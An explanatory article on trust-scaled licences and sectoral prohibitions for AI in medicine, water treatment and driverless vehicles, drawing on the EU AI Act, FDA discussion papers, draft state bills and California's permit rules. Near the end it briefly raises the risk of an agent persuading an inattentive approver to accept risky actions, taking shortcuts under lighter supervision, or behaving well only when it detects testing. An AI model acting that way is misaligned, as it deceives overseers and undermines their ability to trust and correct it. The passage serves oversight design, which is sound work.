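# Trust-scaled licensing and sectoral prohibitions for critical AI deployments

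## What are trust-scaled licences and sectoral prohibitions?

Trust-scaled licences and sectoral prohibitions are legal limits on what AI systems may do in work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, transport and policing. Utah uses a trust-scaled licence to let an AI system renew certain prescriptions, with human review that loosens in stages. Illinois has a sectoral prohibition on AI systems acting as therapists.

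A licence is permission from a public authority that a person or company needs before lawfully starting an activity. Most licences limit what the holder may do. A nurse practitioner and a surgeon may both treat patients, for example, but each may do only certain things, for certain patients, with a certain amount of independence. The scope of an AI licence similarly sets which tasks the system may perform, where, for whom, in what volume and with how much human supervision. A licence is trust-scaled when its scope widens as evidence accumulates that the system is reliable, and narrows when the evidence worsens. Each level of scope is called a step and has its own conditions for moving up or down.

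A sectoral prohibition bars AI operators from a sector, an occupation or a type of decision, however well they perform there. An AI operator is an AI system that makes decisions or takes actions itself, rather than advising a person who decides. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* illustrates the difference with examples from radiology. A tool that shows a radiologist how likely an X-ray is to be abnormal is an adviser, whereas a system that picks out the normal X-rays and writes the reports on them without a radiologist is an AI operator. The European Union has already approved one such system, ChestLink.

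Any such system has a developer, the company that builds it, and a deployer, the company (a hospital, say) that uses it in a service. In the EU's AI Act, reproduced verbatim in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the developer is usually the "provider", and "operator" covers everyone in the supply chain from the provider to the importer. "Operator" in the Act therefore refers to people and organisations, not to an AI operator, which is a machine.

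### What a rule can scale with

Anyone who wants stricter rules for riskier AI has to choose something to measure. The EU AI Act mainly measures the danger of the use. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence act*, describes four tiers:

- minimal risk, such as spam filters and video games, which the Act leaves alone
- limited risk, such as chatbots, whose makers must tell users that they are dealing with AI
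- high risk, such as diagnosing disease, recruitment and autonomous driving, where a system must meet requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision before it reaches the market
- unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which the Act bans.

A system's tier depends on the purpose its developer intends for it. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider whether such systems have already caused harm, how far they act on their own and whether anyone can reverse their mistakes. It assesses the kind of use rather than the individual product, so a careful product sits in the same tier as a careless one. Most of the high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical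 devices.

A rule can instead depend on the model's capabilities. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed special rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly, so the rules need a trigger that a regulator can see in advance. They suggested starting with the computing power used in training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving frontier models, also relied on a computing threshold. The EU also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those whose capabilities create "systemic risk". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Risk levels* that the four tiers do not apply to general-purpose models.

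Trust-scaled licensing adds a third measure, which is how the particular system has performed in this job while someone was checking its work. Two products for the same job, with equally capable models, can be on different licensing steps because one has handled fifty thousand cases with few errors and the other was introduced last week.

The X-ray reader is high-risk when classified by use but needs no licence when classified by capability. A table from the European Commission's guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, shows that every medical device of class IIa or above meets the high-risk test. Diagnostic software generally falls into those classes, and the X-ray reader stays high-risk however many films it has read. The capability measure excludes it because Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models, even dangerous ones, out of their definition, on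 the ground that more targeted rules would suit them better.

Under a trust-scaled licence, what a system may do depends on its record and can change over time. An authority might begin by letting an AI X-ray reader draft reports that a radiologist must sign. If it missed few enough abnormalities over an agreed number of films, the authority might let it report normal films of adults on its own. A major software update, or a move to a hospital with different scanners and sicker patients, could return it to the previous stage. If the most capable model in the world were used to sort spam, its use would fall in the minimal tier, but the frontier proposals would still require a full licence. A trust-scaled scheme would not regulate it, because its mistakes would do little harm.

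A system's track record is the only one of these measures that can be used to distinguish a good system from a bad one in the same job. But a new system has no record, so the first step always has to rest on something else, such as tests, trials or close supervision. Waiting for a record is also no use against a harm that need happen only once, such as help with a weapon, which is why capability rules exist. A sensible regime would probably use the danger of the work to decide which jobs need a licence, and the record to decide how much each licence allows.

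### Licences, liability and certificates

Without a licence requirement, the law mostly deals with a bad product after it has hurt someone. *Certified Safe* describes how this changed for drugs in the United States. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic compound found in antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The following year Congress required firms to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

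Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, is the main alternative. It applies after harm occurs, but the threat of damages also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*. They argue that prevention is worth more when the harm can't be reversed or arrives too fast for a remedy to matter. Responding afterwards works better when harms are hard to predict, because rules written in advance for a technology with so many uses can easily forbid too much.

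Developers bear the initial cost of complying with a licence and usually pass it on to customers, but the cost of an accident falls first on the victim. The victim then has to find a lawyer, and a large group of people with small losses may never sue. AI prescribing looks like a strong case for a licence, because a dangerous drug interaction can be irreversible and the patient may never learn that software was at fault. Licensing also lets the authority stop a service before anyone gets hurt, because it only has to prove that the service is unlicensed.

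A certificate, by contrast, is a statement that a product or company meets some standard. It is often voluntary, so a company that fails to get one can still operate. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification was useful for spreading good practice and building organisations able to assess AI, but probably not enough for frontier models.

A compulsory check may still fall short of a licence. For most stand-alone high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, the developer must assess its own system, without an outside body taking part or an authority approving the result. The rules for medical devices are closer to licensing. An outside assessor examines the product and issues a certificate, which is valid for up to five years at a time in AGORA's text of the Act and which the assessor can restrict, suspend or withdraw. The product needs this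 certificate to reach the market, but the assessor is usually a private firm designated by the state, so the certificate is not quite permission from a public authority.

### From frontier models to particular services

The first detailed proposals for AI licences, now of historical interest, concerned models. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, from AI companies, universities and research institutes, described a deployment licence that developers would need before releasing a frontier model widely. A developer would keep the licence only while it showed compliance with safety standards. They compared this with the testing of medicines before sale. They also considered a licence for development, because a model can be stolen before its release and companies use new models internally first. One precedent they cited was experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing.

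They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that requiring licences for the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

*Certified Safe* worked out the procedure a year later and called it "approval regulation". Under this approach, a firm may not sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The paper based the procedure on the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft designs. A firm planning a large training run would first apply for a Training Authorization, giving its timetable, its forecast of the model's capabilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the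 experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions of lawful deployment.

*Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the idea's public supporters in 2023. Congress enacted neither scheme. Both are also of limited use here because they would have assessed what a model could do, while a hospital or a patient mostly wants to know how well a system does one job.

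In 2025 and 2026 the argument moved to particular services, particularly medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) began by contrasting general models, which can be used for almost any task, with the more than one thousand AI tools the FDA had cleared as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Responsibility for a general model is also harder to assign, because one company may build it, another adapt it and a third supply the plug-ins. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill to let AI prescribe without human sign-off, meaning a named person's approval of each decision before it takes effect.

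One proposal is to license AI somewhat as states license doctors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces the comparison. An AI system would pass examinations, serve a supervised "residency" in selected health systems and receive a defined scope of practice. It would then take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a system on a restricted licence, and the developer for one with more autonomy.

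In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at or above the human median on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for that setting, lasting a year or two. The licence might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

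An examination score is evidence of capability. The scheme is trust-scaled because the reviewed cases begin a record. Bergman objects that federal review of frontier models, which a 2026 executive order made voluntary, examines the model while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

Who would hold such a licence is less settled. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the 2025 proposal would license the developer for the base model, and the authority would set the licence's scope. In Bergman's example, the licence covers one system in one clinic. The choice matters for trust-scaling because a licence that covers every hospital pools records that may have little to do with each other.

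### Why a ban and a licence belong together

A sectoral prohibition is, in a sense, a licence with a scope of zero. The system may not do that line of work for anyone, even under supervision, if the machine still makes the decision. Good results can widen the scope of a trust-scaled licence and bad results can reduce it to zero, but a prohibition stays in place whatever the results until lawmakers change it.

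A ban with exceptions falls between a licence and an outright prohibition. The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance and strictly limit when, where and on whom it is used. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results from that use.

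The exception already has most of the parts of a narrow licence, including an application, an authority that can refuse it, and a defined scope. But the judge decides only whether a particular search is necessary and proportionate, and the police would not gain a wider power however many accurate searches they had made. To turn the exception into the first step of a trust-scaled licence, lawmakers would have to collect the results of each use and state in advance which results would widen the scope.

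Whether lawmakers should allow a sectoral prohibition to be lifted depends on why they imposed it. If they banned AI because it does the job badly, the ban is in effect a licence whose first level no system has reached yet, and the law could specify the evidence needed to reach it. If the reason is that a person ought to do the job, no record of AI performance could answer the objection.

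## How could a licence widen as an AI system earns trust?

Lawmakers who want a licence to reflect a good record have to decide what the record should include and what it should allow a company to do. The *Clinical AI Services Act* covers both unusually fully. It is a draft model bill that legislators submitted to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces template laws for US states. Under the draft, a company with a new AI clinical service would start on a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. The state could restrict the service to certain counties, cap its number of patients, limit the conditions it handles and require physicians to review a set number of its decisions. The company could apply for a full licence once the service performed at least as well as human clinicians.

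### What the licence has to specify

A licence can widen in several ways, and evidence that supports one may do little to support another. Suppose an AI system has renewed ten thousand prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets while a pharmacist checked every one. That is good evidence for letting it renew the same tablets with fewer checks, but hardly any evidence that it can diagnose high blood pressure. So the licence has to set each limit separately, starting with the tasks the system may do and where it may do them.

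A licence needs a separate limit on the number of cases a system handles because software repeats its mistakes. If a system makes one serious error in every 10,000 cases, it will make about one every twenty months at 500 cases a month and five a month at 50,000. The limit gives the regulator time to find the fault while it affects few people.

How far a licence widens could also depend on the stakes and on whether a mistake can be undone. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, gives the most detailed official treatment of both. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency might rate a product by how independently it acts and by the possible consequences of a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat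 would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. A doctor can change an antibiotic the next day but may not be able to stop a brain bleed caused by the stroke treatment.

ALEC's draft also considers both how independently the system acts and how serious the patient's condition is. A fully autonomous service would always need a licence, while a system that only advises would need one only if the condition was critical or urgent and people relied on the system in place of their own judgement. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a similar bill from a US think tank, uses the same two scales.

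A new system has no track record, so its first licence has to depend on a test. The FDA is considering something like a medical board exam, followed by a check in realistic clinical conditions. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists what the exam would cover: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and performance across different populations. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes several options for the clinical check, including tests on past patients' data and "shadow deployment", in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The manufacturer would set the tests and pass marks in advance. The FDA might compare the results with those of a median clinician or with the consensus of an expert panel. The panel is probably the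 harder standard, since it would catch some of the median clinician's mistakes.

Under ALEC's draft, a company that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days if the state fails to decide on its application within 90 days (120 in some cases). This is a weakness because the regulator would be relying on the company's word at the only stage with no record to check it against.

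To move up from supervised to autonomous work, a company would submit safety data showing that its service equals or beats human benchmarks. The benchmarks should include separate results for different patient groups and separate rates of false alarms and missed cases, because a system's average performance can improve while its performance on a rare and dangerous condition gets worse.

The draft would also exempt some patients from its limits on geography and volume. The exemption covers consenting patients whom a physician certifies as "high-need", including the terminally ill, people who can't see a doctor soon enough and people with several chronic conditions. A great many older people have several chronic conditions. There is a humane case for the exemption, but it could turn a small trial into a large one made up of the patients with the most to lose from an error.

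Narrowing a licence should be quicker than widening it, because every week of delay can hurt someone. ALEC's draft would require annual performance reports, and the state could suspend a licence if they showed "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as the patients, the data or the model change, but a year is a long time to wait to find that out. The FDA is considering a mix of repeated exams, clinicians' review of sampled cases and continuous monitoring for decline. ALEC's draft also presumes that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data, which fits badly with a scheme in which the company is supposed to earn each widening of its licence.

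An expiry date helps because it makes the company produce evidence that it should keep its licence. Without one, the regulator would have to find a reason to narrow the licence. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a licence that expires after one or two years.

Updates are harder to write rules for. The FDA already lets manufacturers of AI devices file a plan of future changes and make the changes it covers without a new application. But a hospital product often runs on another company's general model, which that company may change at any time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. ALEC would make companies keep every version of a system for two years so that auditors could replay a decision.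 It exempts inaccessible third-party components such as general language models, even though these may have done the reasoning behind the decision.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues propose a clinician-style licence. According to Penn LDI, the AI system would do a "residency" in nationally accredited implementation centres after the exam. A hospital's AI committee would then decide which licensed functions the system could perform there, much as hospitals decide which operations a licensed surgeon may do. The committee would monitor local results and could switch the system off if they fell below a threshold.

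Having both a licence and local permission is sensible, because a system that works well in one place may not work well in another. Bergman told Penn LDI that the lesson of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, was that a vendor's favourable reports do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients.

Digital boards would handle complaints and could order a developer to patch a system or add safeguards. They would also publish a database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. If one hospital had a problem with a model, other hospitals using it would then learn of the fault instead of having to find it themselves.

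In the accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They object that someone has to assess a model's particular dangers before it reaches patients, so some central regulation will probably have to stay. They think it is still unresolved who takes responsibility for AI decisions and pays for the errors. They add that medical boards are well placed to license doctors, but that it is unclear whether anyone can build boards with the expertise to license AI.

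The proposal partly answers the point about central regulation, since the FDA would still assess products before sale, but it does not resolve the doubt about the boards' expertise. In comments to the medical news site Medscape, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Bressman acknowledged that many details are missing and said the framework was not a step-by-step guide. Bressman thinks the most important part may be stronger oversight after release, which is "not the strength of the FDA".

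The idea has nevertheless reached the FDA. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper cites licensure-style proposals, and that the FDA would test the finished product rather than the general model inside it. The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade is easier to defend if the early release is small. But the FDA stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do any of this. Covington adds that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise finds that existing frameworks generally do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows.

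### Levels of autonomy and certificates

A licence that merely requires "human oversight" could mean almost anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers more exact terms. It concerns agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools, and defines five levels by the role left to the user:

- At level 1 the user is an "operator", who plans and decides while the agent helps on request.
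- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives advice and preferences while the agent does the planning and the work.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log to read and an emergency off-switch.

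Autonomy in this sense is a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop for approval at every step. Autonomy is also separate from the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little damage. A regulator can therefore reduce danger by taking away tools, adding supervision, or both.

The essay proposes "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The certifying body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate.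 The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool for editing databases would have to apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Testers set a pass mark and first run the agent with no human help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, they add the kind of help an approver gives, then a consultant's, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit how independently it acts. A capable agent might be rated level 5 because it can pass without help, even if its developer has told it to consult people. The certifying body would also need to test whether the agent stops when it should.

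Certificates also take no account of past performance, so an agent could work faultlessly at level 3 for years without getting any closer to level 4. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, instead grades the evidence for a system's authority. At level T1, the evidence covers only narrow, largely predefined behaviour. At T3, it covers a complete task under tested conditions. T5, the top level, requires a continuing process for checking whether old evidence still justifies the system's authority after changes. A trust-scaled licence needs one scale for a system's independence and another for the evidence behind it.

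### Can a score justify permission?

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would turn the decision into arithmetic. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score rates a particular system, in a particular use and country, from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

- Risk, the likelihood and severity of harm
- Alignment, how well the system's behaviour fits its intended goals, professional norms and the law
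- Externality, the effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs
- Control, how reliably people can override the system or shut it down
- Auditability, the completeness of its logs and data records.

The assessment gives a system five scores, one for each dimension. In safety-critical work, the regulator sets a threshold for each dimension and approves the system only if *sᵢ* ≥ *τᵢ* for every dimension *i*, where *s* is the score and *τ* the threshold. Suppose every threshold is 70 and a hospital system scores 95, 92, 90, 40 and 91, with the 40 for Control. The application fails because of the Control score, even though the average is almost 82. It should fail if staff can't reliably shut the system down. The regulator can also approve a system with conditions, such as a human veto. Each certificate expires, and the regulator can revoke it earlier after a serious incident,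 if evidence turns out to be false, or if the system changes beyond its approved scope.

For dangerous uses, a stricter rule requires the bottom of each score's margin of error to clear the threshold. A system that scores 75, with a range from 66 to 84, would fail. If more cases narrowed the range to between 71 and 79, it would pass without having improved. The rule neatly makes permission depend on the amount of evidence as well as on the result.

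Saparning gives no formula for calculating the scores and reports no trial. It defines Risk and Externality as measures of harm, yet a system passes by scoring above a minimum, so on those two scales a higher score must presumably mean less harm. It also puts racial discrimination and unemployment on the single Externality scale and doesn't specify how many points each is worth. A single score could justify refusing permission if it measured something essential, such as whether the off-switch works, but it can't justify granting permission, because a regulator would still need to know which failures the score reflects, whom they would hurt and whether anyone could stop them in time.

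### Licensing by stage of development

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, also proposes three tiers of licence, but a system does not move from one to the next. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Data centres and cloud providers able to perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence.

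The regulator could also prohibit some capabilities, including the ability to escape a designated environment or to improve AI systems. These rules target one-off catastrophes and would miss more ordinary failures. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase a model's capabilities. A company could therefore connect an unmodified model to a town's water supply, and the application licence would not require anyone to check how well the model controls chlorine levels.

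### Who pays when the system is wrong

Bressman and colleagues would tie liability to control. It would pass to the developer as a system gains autonomy, but stay with the supervising clinician and the hospital for higher-risk functions. Whoever had the best chance to prevent a mistake would then pay for it. It is less clear who would pay when a highly autonomous system does high-risk work, since both parts of the rule seem to apply. The rule is also hard on a clinician who nominally supervises hundreds of decisions a day.

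ALEC's draft makes the licensed company responsible from the start. The company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for instance $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. If the company closed, the cover would have to continue until a year after patients lose the right to sue. During the provisional stage, however, the draft caps damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct. Patients would therefore bear part of the risk when there is the least evidence about the system. If a state wants to encourage early trials, it would be fairer for the state to pay the damages above the cap from public funds.

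Saparning expects insurers to become the main enforcers, by refusing to cover any system without a valid certificate. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new system has none. Starting small helps here too, because a cap on the number of patients limits the insurer's possible loss.

### An invented example: a water utility

A hypothetical water utility has three treatment plants and an AI system that sets chlorine doses and pump schedules. Too little chlorine lets germs through, and too much can make people ill. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for explicit boundaries in electricity grids between advice, action that a person approves, and autonomous control. The same divisions suit water. The figures below are invented.

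| Step | Scope | Supervision | What moves it down | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Suggests doses and pump schedules at all three plants | An engineer makes every change | Two unsafe suggestions in a month: licence suspended | The utility |
| 2. Action after approval | Makes the same changes itself | A named engineer approves each one | One approved change that breaks a legal limit, or engineers who approve more than 5% of planted errors: back to step 1 | The utility, unless a software defect misled the engineer |
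| 3. Action within fixed limits | Keeps chlorine between 0.6 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, in small adjustments | Control-room staff watch the alarms and can take over | One attempt to exceed the limits, or one failed handover to staff: back to step 2 | The developer for dosing decisions; the utility for sensors, limits and staff |
| 4. Running one plant alone | All routine decisions at the smallest plant, which the other two can replace | An engineer on call within 30 minutes, with a remote off-switch | A missed alarm, a gap in the logs or any software change: back to step 3 until retested | The developer for the system's decisions; the utility for equipment and the on-call response |

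The planted errors at step 2 are deliberately bad proposals that test whether the engineers read each proposal before approving it, since approval is no safeguard otherwise. Separate software stops the bad proposals from taking effect. At step 3, a simple controller outside the AI system enforces the chlorine limits, so they hold even if the AI system fails.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is the largest, because from step 3 on no person sees a decision before it affects the water. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition at a similar point, where a system goes from advising to carrying out delegated work.

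Liability moves to the developer at step 3 because nobody at the utility has had a chance to reject the decision. But a household with contaminated water should not have to work out whether a sensor or an algorithm was at fault. The licence could let residents claim from the utility in every case and let the utility recover the money from the developer. Before step 3 began, the developer would have to show that it had insurance for this.

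### Does success at one step predict success at the next?

The whole scheme assumes that good performance on one task predicts good performance on others, an idea the proposals mostly borrow from the training of doctors. This is a reasonable assumption about people, since a junior doctor who does well under supervision has usually acquired some general caution and judgement. But Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, told Medscape that AI systems can give humanlike answers while working nothing like a person. Awesome Capital reproduces McCoy's warning about their "fragile frontier", which is that a model may do extremely well on one test and fail abysmally on another. Widening a licence from chlorine to pump repairs because of good chlorine results would ignore that risk.

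Even when the task stays the same, the record at step 2 reflects the engineer and the system together, so it doesn't by itself show how the system would perform without the engineer. Suppose engineers reject 3% of the proposed changes, and those are the dangerous ones. The water will stay safe and the utility will have an excellent record to show the regulator, but without the engineers, 3% of changes would have been dangerous. The FDA has noticed this problem, and DHInsights reports that the agency might judge a product by the performance of clinician and device together, or of the device alone, depending on its intended use.

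A supervised record can also make a good system look mediocre. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) describes an interview in which Emanuel suggests that human oversight may make results worse as models become more accurate. Either way, the remedy is to log what the system would have done before the engineer sees its proposal, and to judge the system on that log.

Higher steps also require an AI system to recognise when to call a person, a skill that lower steps barely test. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams. At step 2 every decision goes to an engineer, so a system can do well without ever flagging a doubtful case. While a system is at step 2, the regulator could require it to mark the cases it would refer to a person at step 3. Reviewers could then check whether it marked the right ones.

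Promotion changes people's incentives as well. Once the utility can save wages by reaching step 4, managers have a reason to classify a near miss as a sensor fault. Engineers who have approved a thousand good proposals may stop reading them, which pushes up the approval rate and makes the system look better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the more troubling possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept risky actions. With less supervision, a system can also take shortcuts that an engineer would have blocked, and a system that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only then.

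A system's record at one step best predicts its performance at the next when the regulator changes one thing at a time. If the plant, the software and the range of doses stay the same and only the approvals stop, most of the old evidence still applies. A system running a plant alone must also handle burst pipes, failed pumps and contaminated chemical deliveries, so it should face a new entry test for those, partly in simulation. Only letting the system act can provide the last piece of evidence. The utility could start step 4 on weekdays, with engineers in the building told to step in only if the water approaches a safety limit. Once that has gone well, it could leave the plant empty at night.

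## What does California's stepwise permit for driverless vehicles show?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed driverless vehicles in steps since 2018. A company first tests its vehicles with a person ready to take the wheel, then tests them without one, and only then may run a commercial service. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted longer and stricter rules, which also admit heavy trucks for the first time. The stepwise system is probably the closest thing to a trust-scaled licence with years of use. Its hardest test came in 2023, when the company Cruise failed to tell the DMV about the worst part of a crash.

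### The three phases

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the first two phases. In the first, a trained test driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and the system, and takes over when necessary. The company needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and it may carry passengers but not charge them. In the second phase, nobody sits in the driver's seat, and staff support the vehicle remotely. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the third phase, deployment, in which the company may charge fares, haul goods or sell the vehicles.

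Before moving up to the next permit, a company must drive a minimum distance in autonomous mode on public roads, across the conditions it wants that permit to cover.

| Before applying for | Light vehicles | Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
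| Total | 100,000 miles | 1,000,000 miles, at least 200,000 of them in California |

A truck company may therefore drive up to 400,000 miles of each phase in other states. The deployment rule is clumsily worded on this point. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) gives 400,000 miles elsewhere and 100,000 in California, which account for only half of the million-mile total it also gives. Covington gives a Californian minimum of 200,000 miles, which fits the rule's wording if the limit applies to each phase.

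Miles a truck drives in another state, such as Texas, count only if the driving there resembled what it will do in California. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules and answers comments on them, lists the points of comparison, including road type, speed, climate and signs. The company must also submit its crash and failure reports for those miles. Out-of-state miles don't count for light vehicles. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each phase. A car that still needs a person ready to take over can go on sale after the first 50,000 miles.

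The rules set no maximum crash rate. A company could have several collisions in its 50,000 miles and still apply, and the DMV would have to judge how much they mattered. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles, and that these totals are far too small to measure the rate of deaths, which are rare. The mileage requirement does ensure that a company has some experience on the relevant roads before it removes the driver.

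Even with a permit, a truck can't carry bulk liquids, oversize loads, household goods for a move, or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. It also can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations.

### Fourteen areas and an undefined standard

Every application must describe a safety case. The argument has to cover 14 areas, ten of which apply from the first day of testing:

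- the intended use
- the system's design
- its integration into the vehicle
- testing
- communication between the vehicle and people
- safety management
- fleet maintenance
- incident response
- the company's response and data collection after a crash
- cybersecurity

Four more apply once the vehicle runs without a driver on board: the conditions in which the system can operate, remote support, interactions with emergency crews, and misuse by passengers or owners.

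Before this, companies could send a voluntary self-assessment to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Covington, these tended to be high-level descriptions, and NHTSA neither approved nor commented on them. The DMV will assess the new safety cases and may bring in outside experts. But it asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, so reviewers have to trust the company to mention tests that went badly. The DMV thought the full evidence might be too technical and voluminous.

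The DMV must approve a deployment if the company's testing satisfies it that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The previous standard was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". As Covington points out, the new rules do not define "unreasonable risk". It could mean more dangerous than an average driver, than a careful and sober one, or than the last system the DMV approved. The rules also leave unclear whether the DMV should approve a robotaxi that halved injuries overall but hit more cyclists than human drivers do.

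The rules do define "imminent hazard", which triggers emergency action, as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. Companies therefore know more about how they could lose a permit than about what will get them one.

### When a company wants to do more

Once a company has a driverless permit, seven kinds of change require a new application:

- a different level of automation
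- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation.

The company has to update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy vehicle, of which up to 200,000 may be in other states. A company still at the driverless testing phase must put a person back at the wheel for these miles, while one already in deployment may do them with or without a driver. A robotaxi company that wants to add motorways therefore has to collect evidence on motorways, however good its record on city streets. This is a sensible way to widen a licence, because each new permission requires evidence about the new task.

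But the list of seven changes leaves out fleet growth. A company needs 25,000 more miles and the DMV's approval to add Sunday service, but not to go from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same streets. The company may state an expected fleet size in its safety case but doesn't have to. The DMV can cut a fleet later, but by then a software fault shared by every car may have harmed many more people than it would have in a small fleet.

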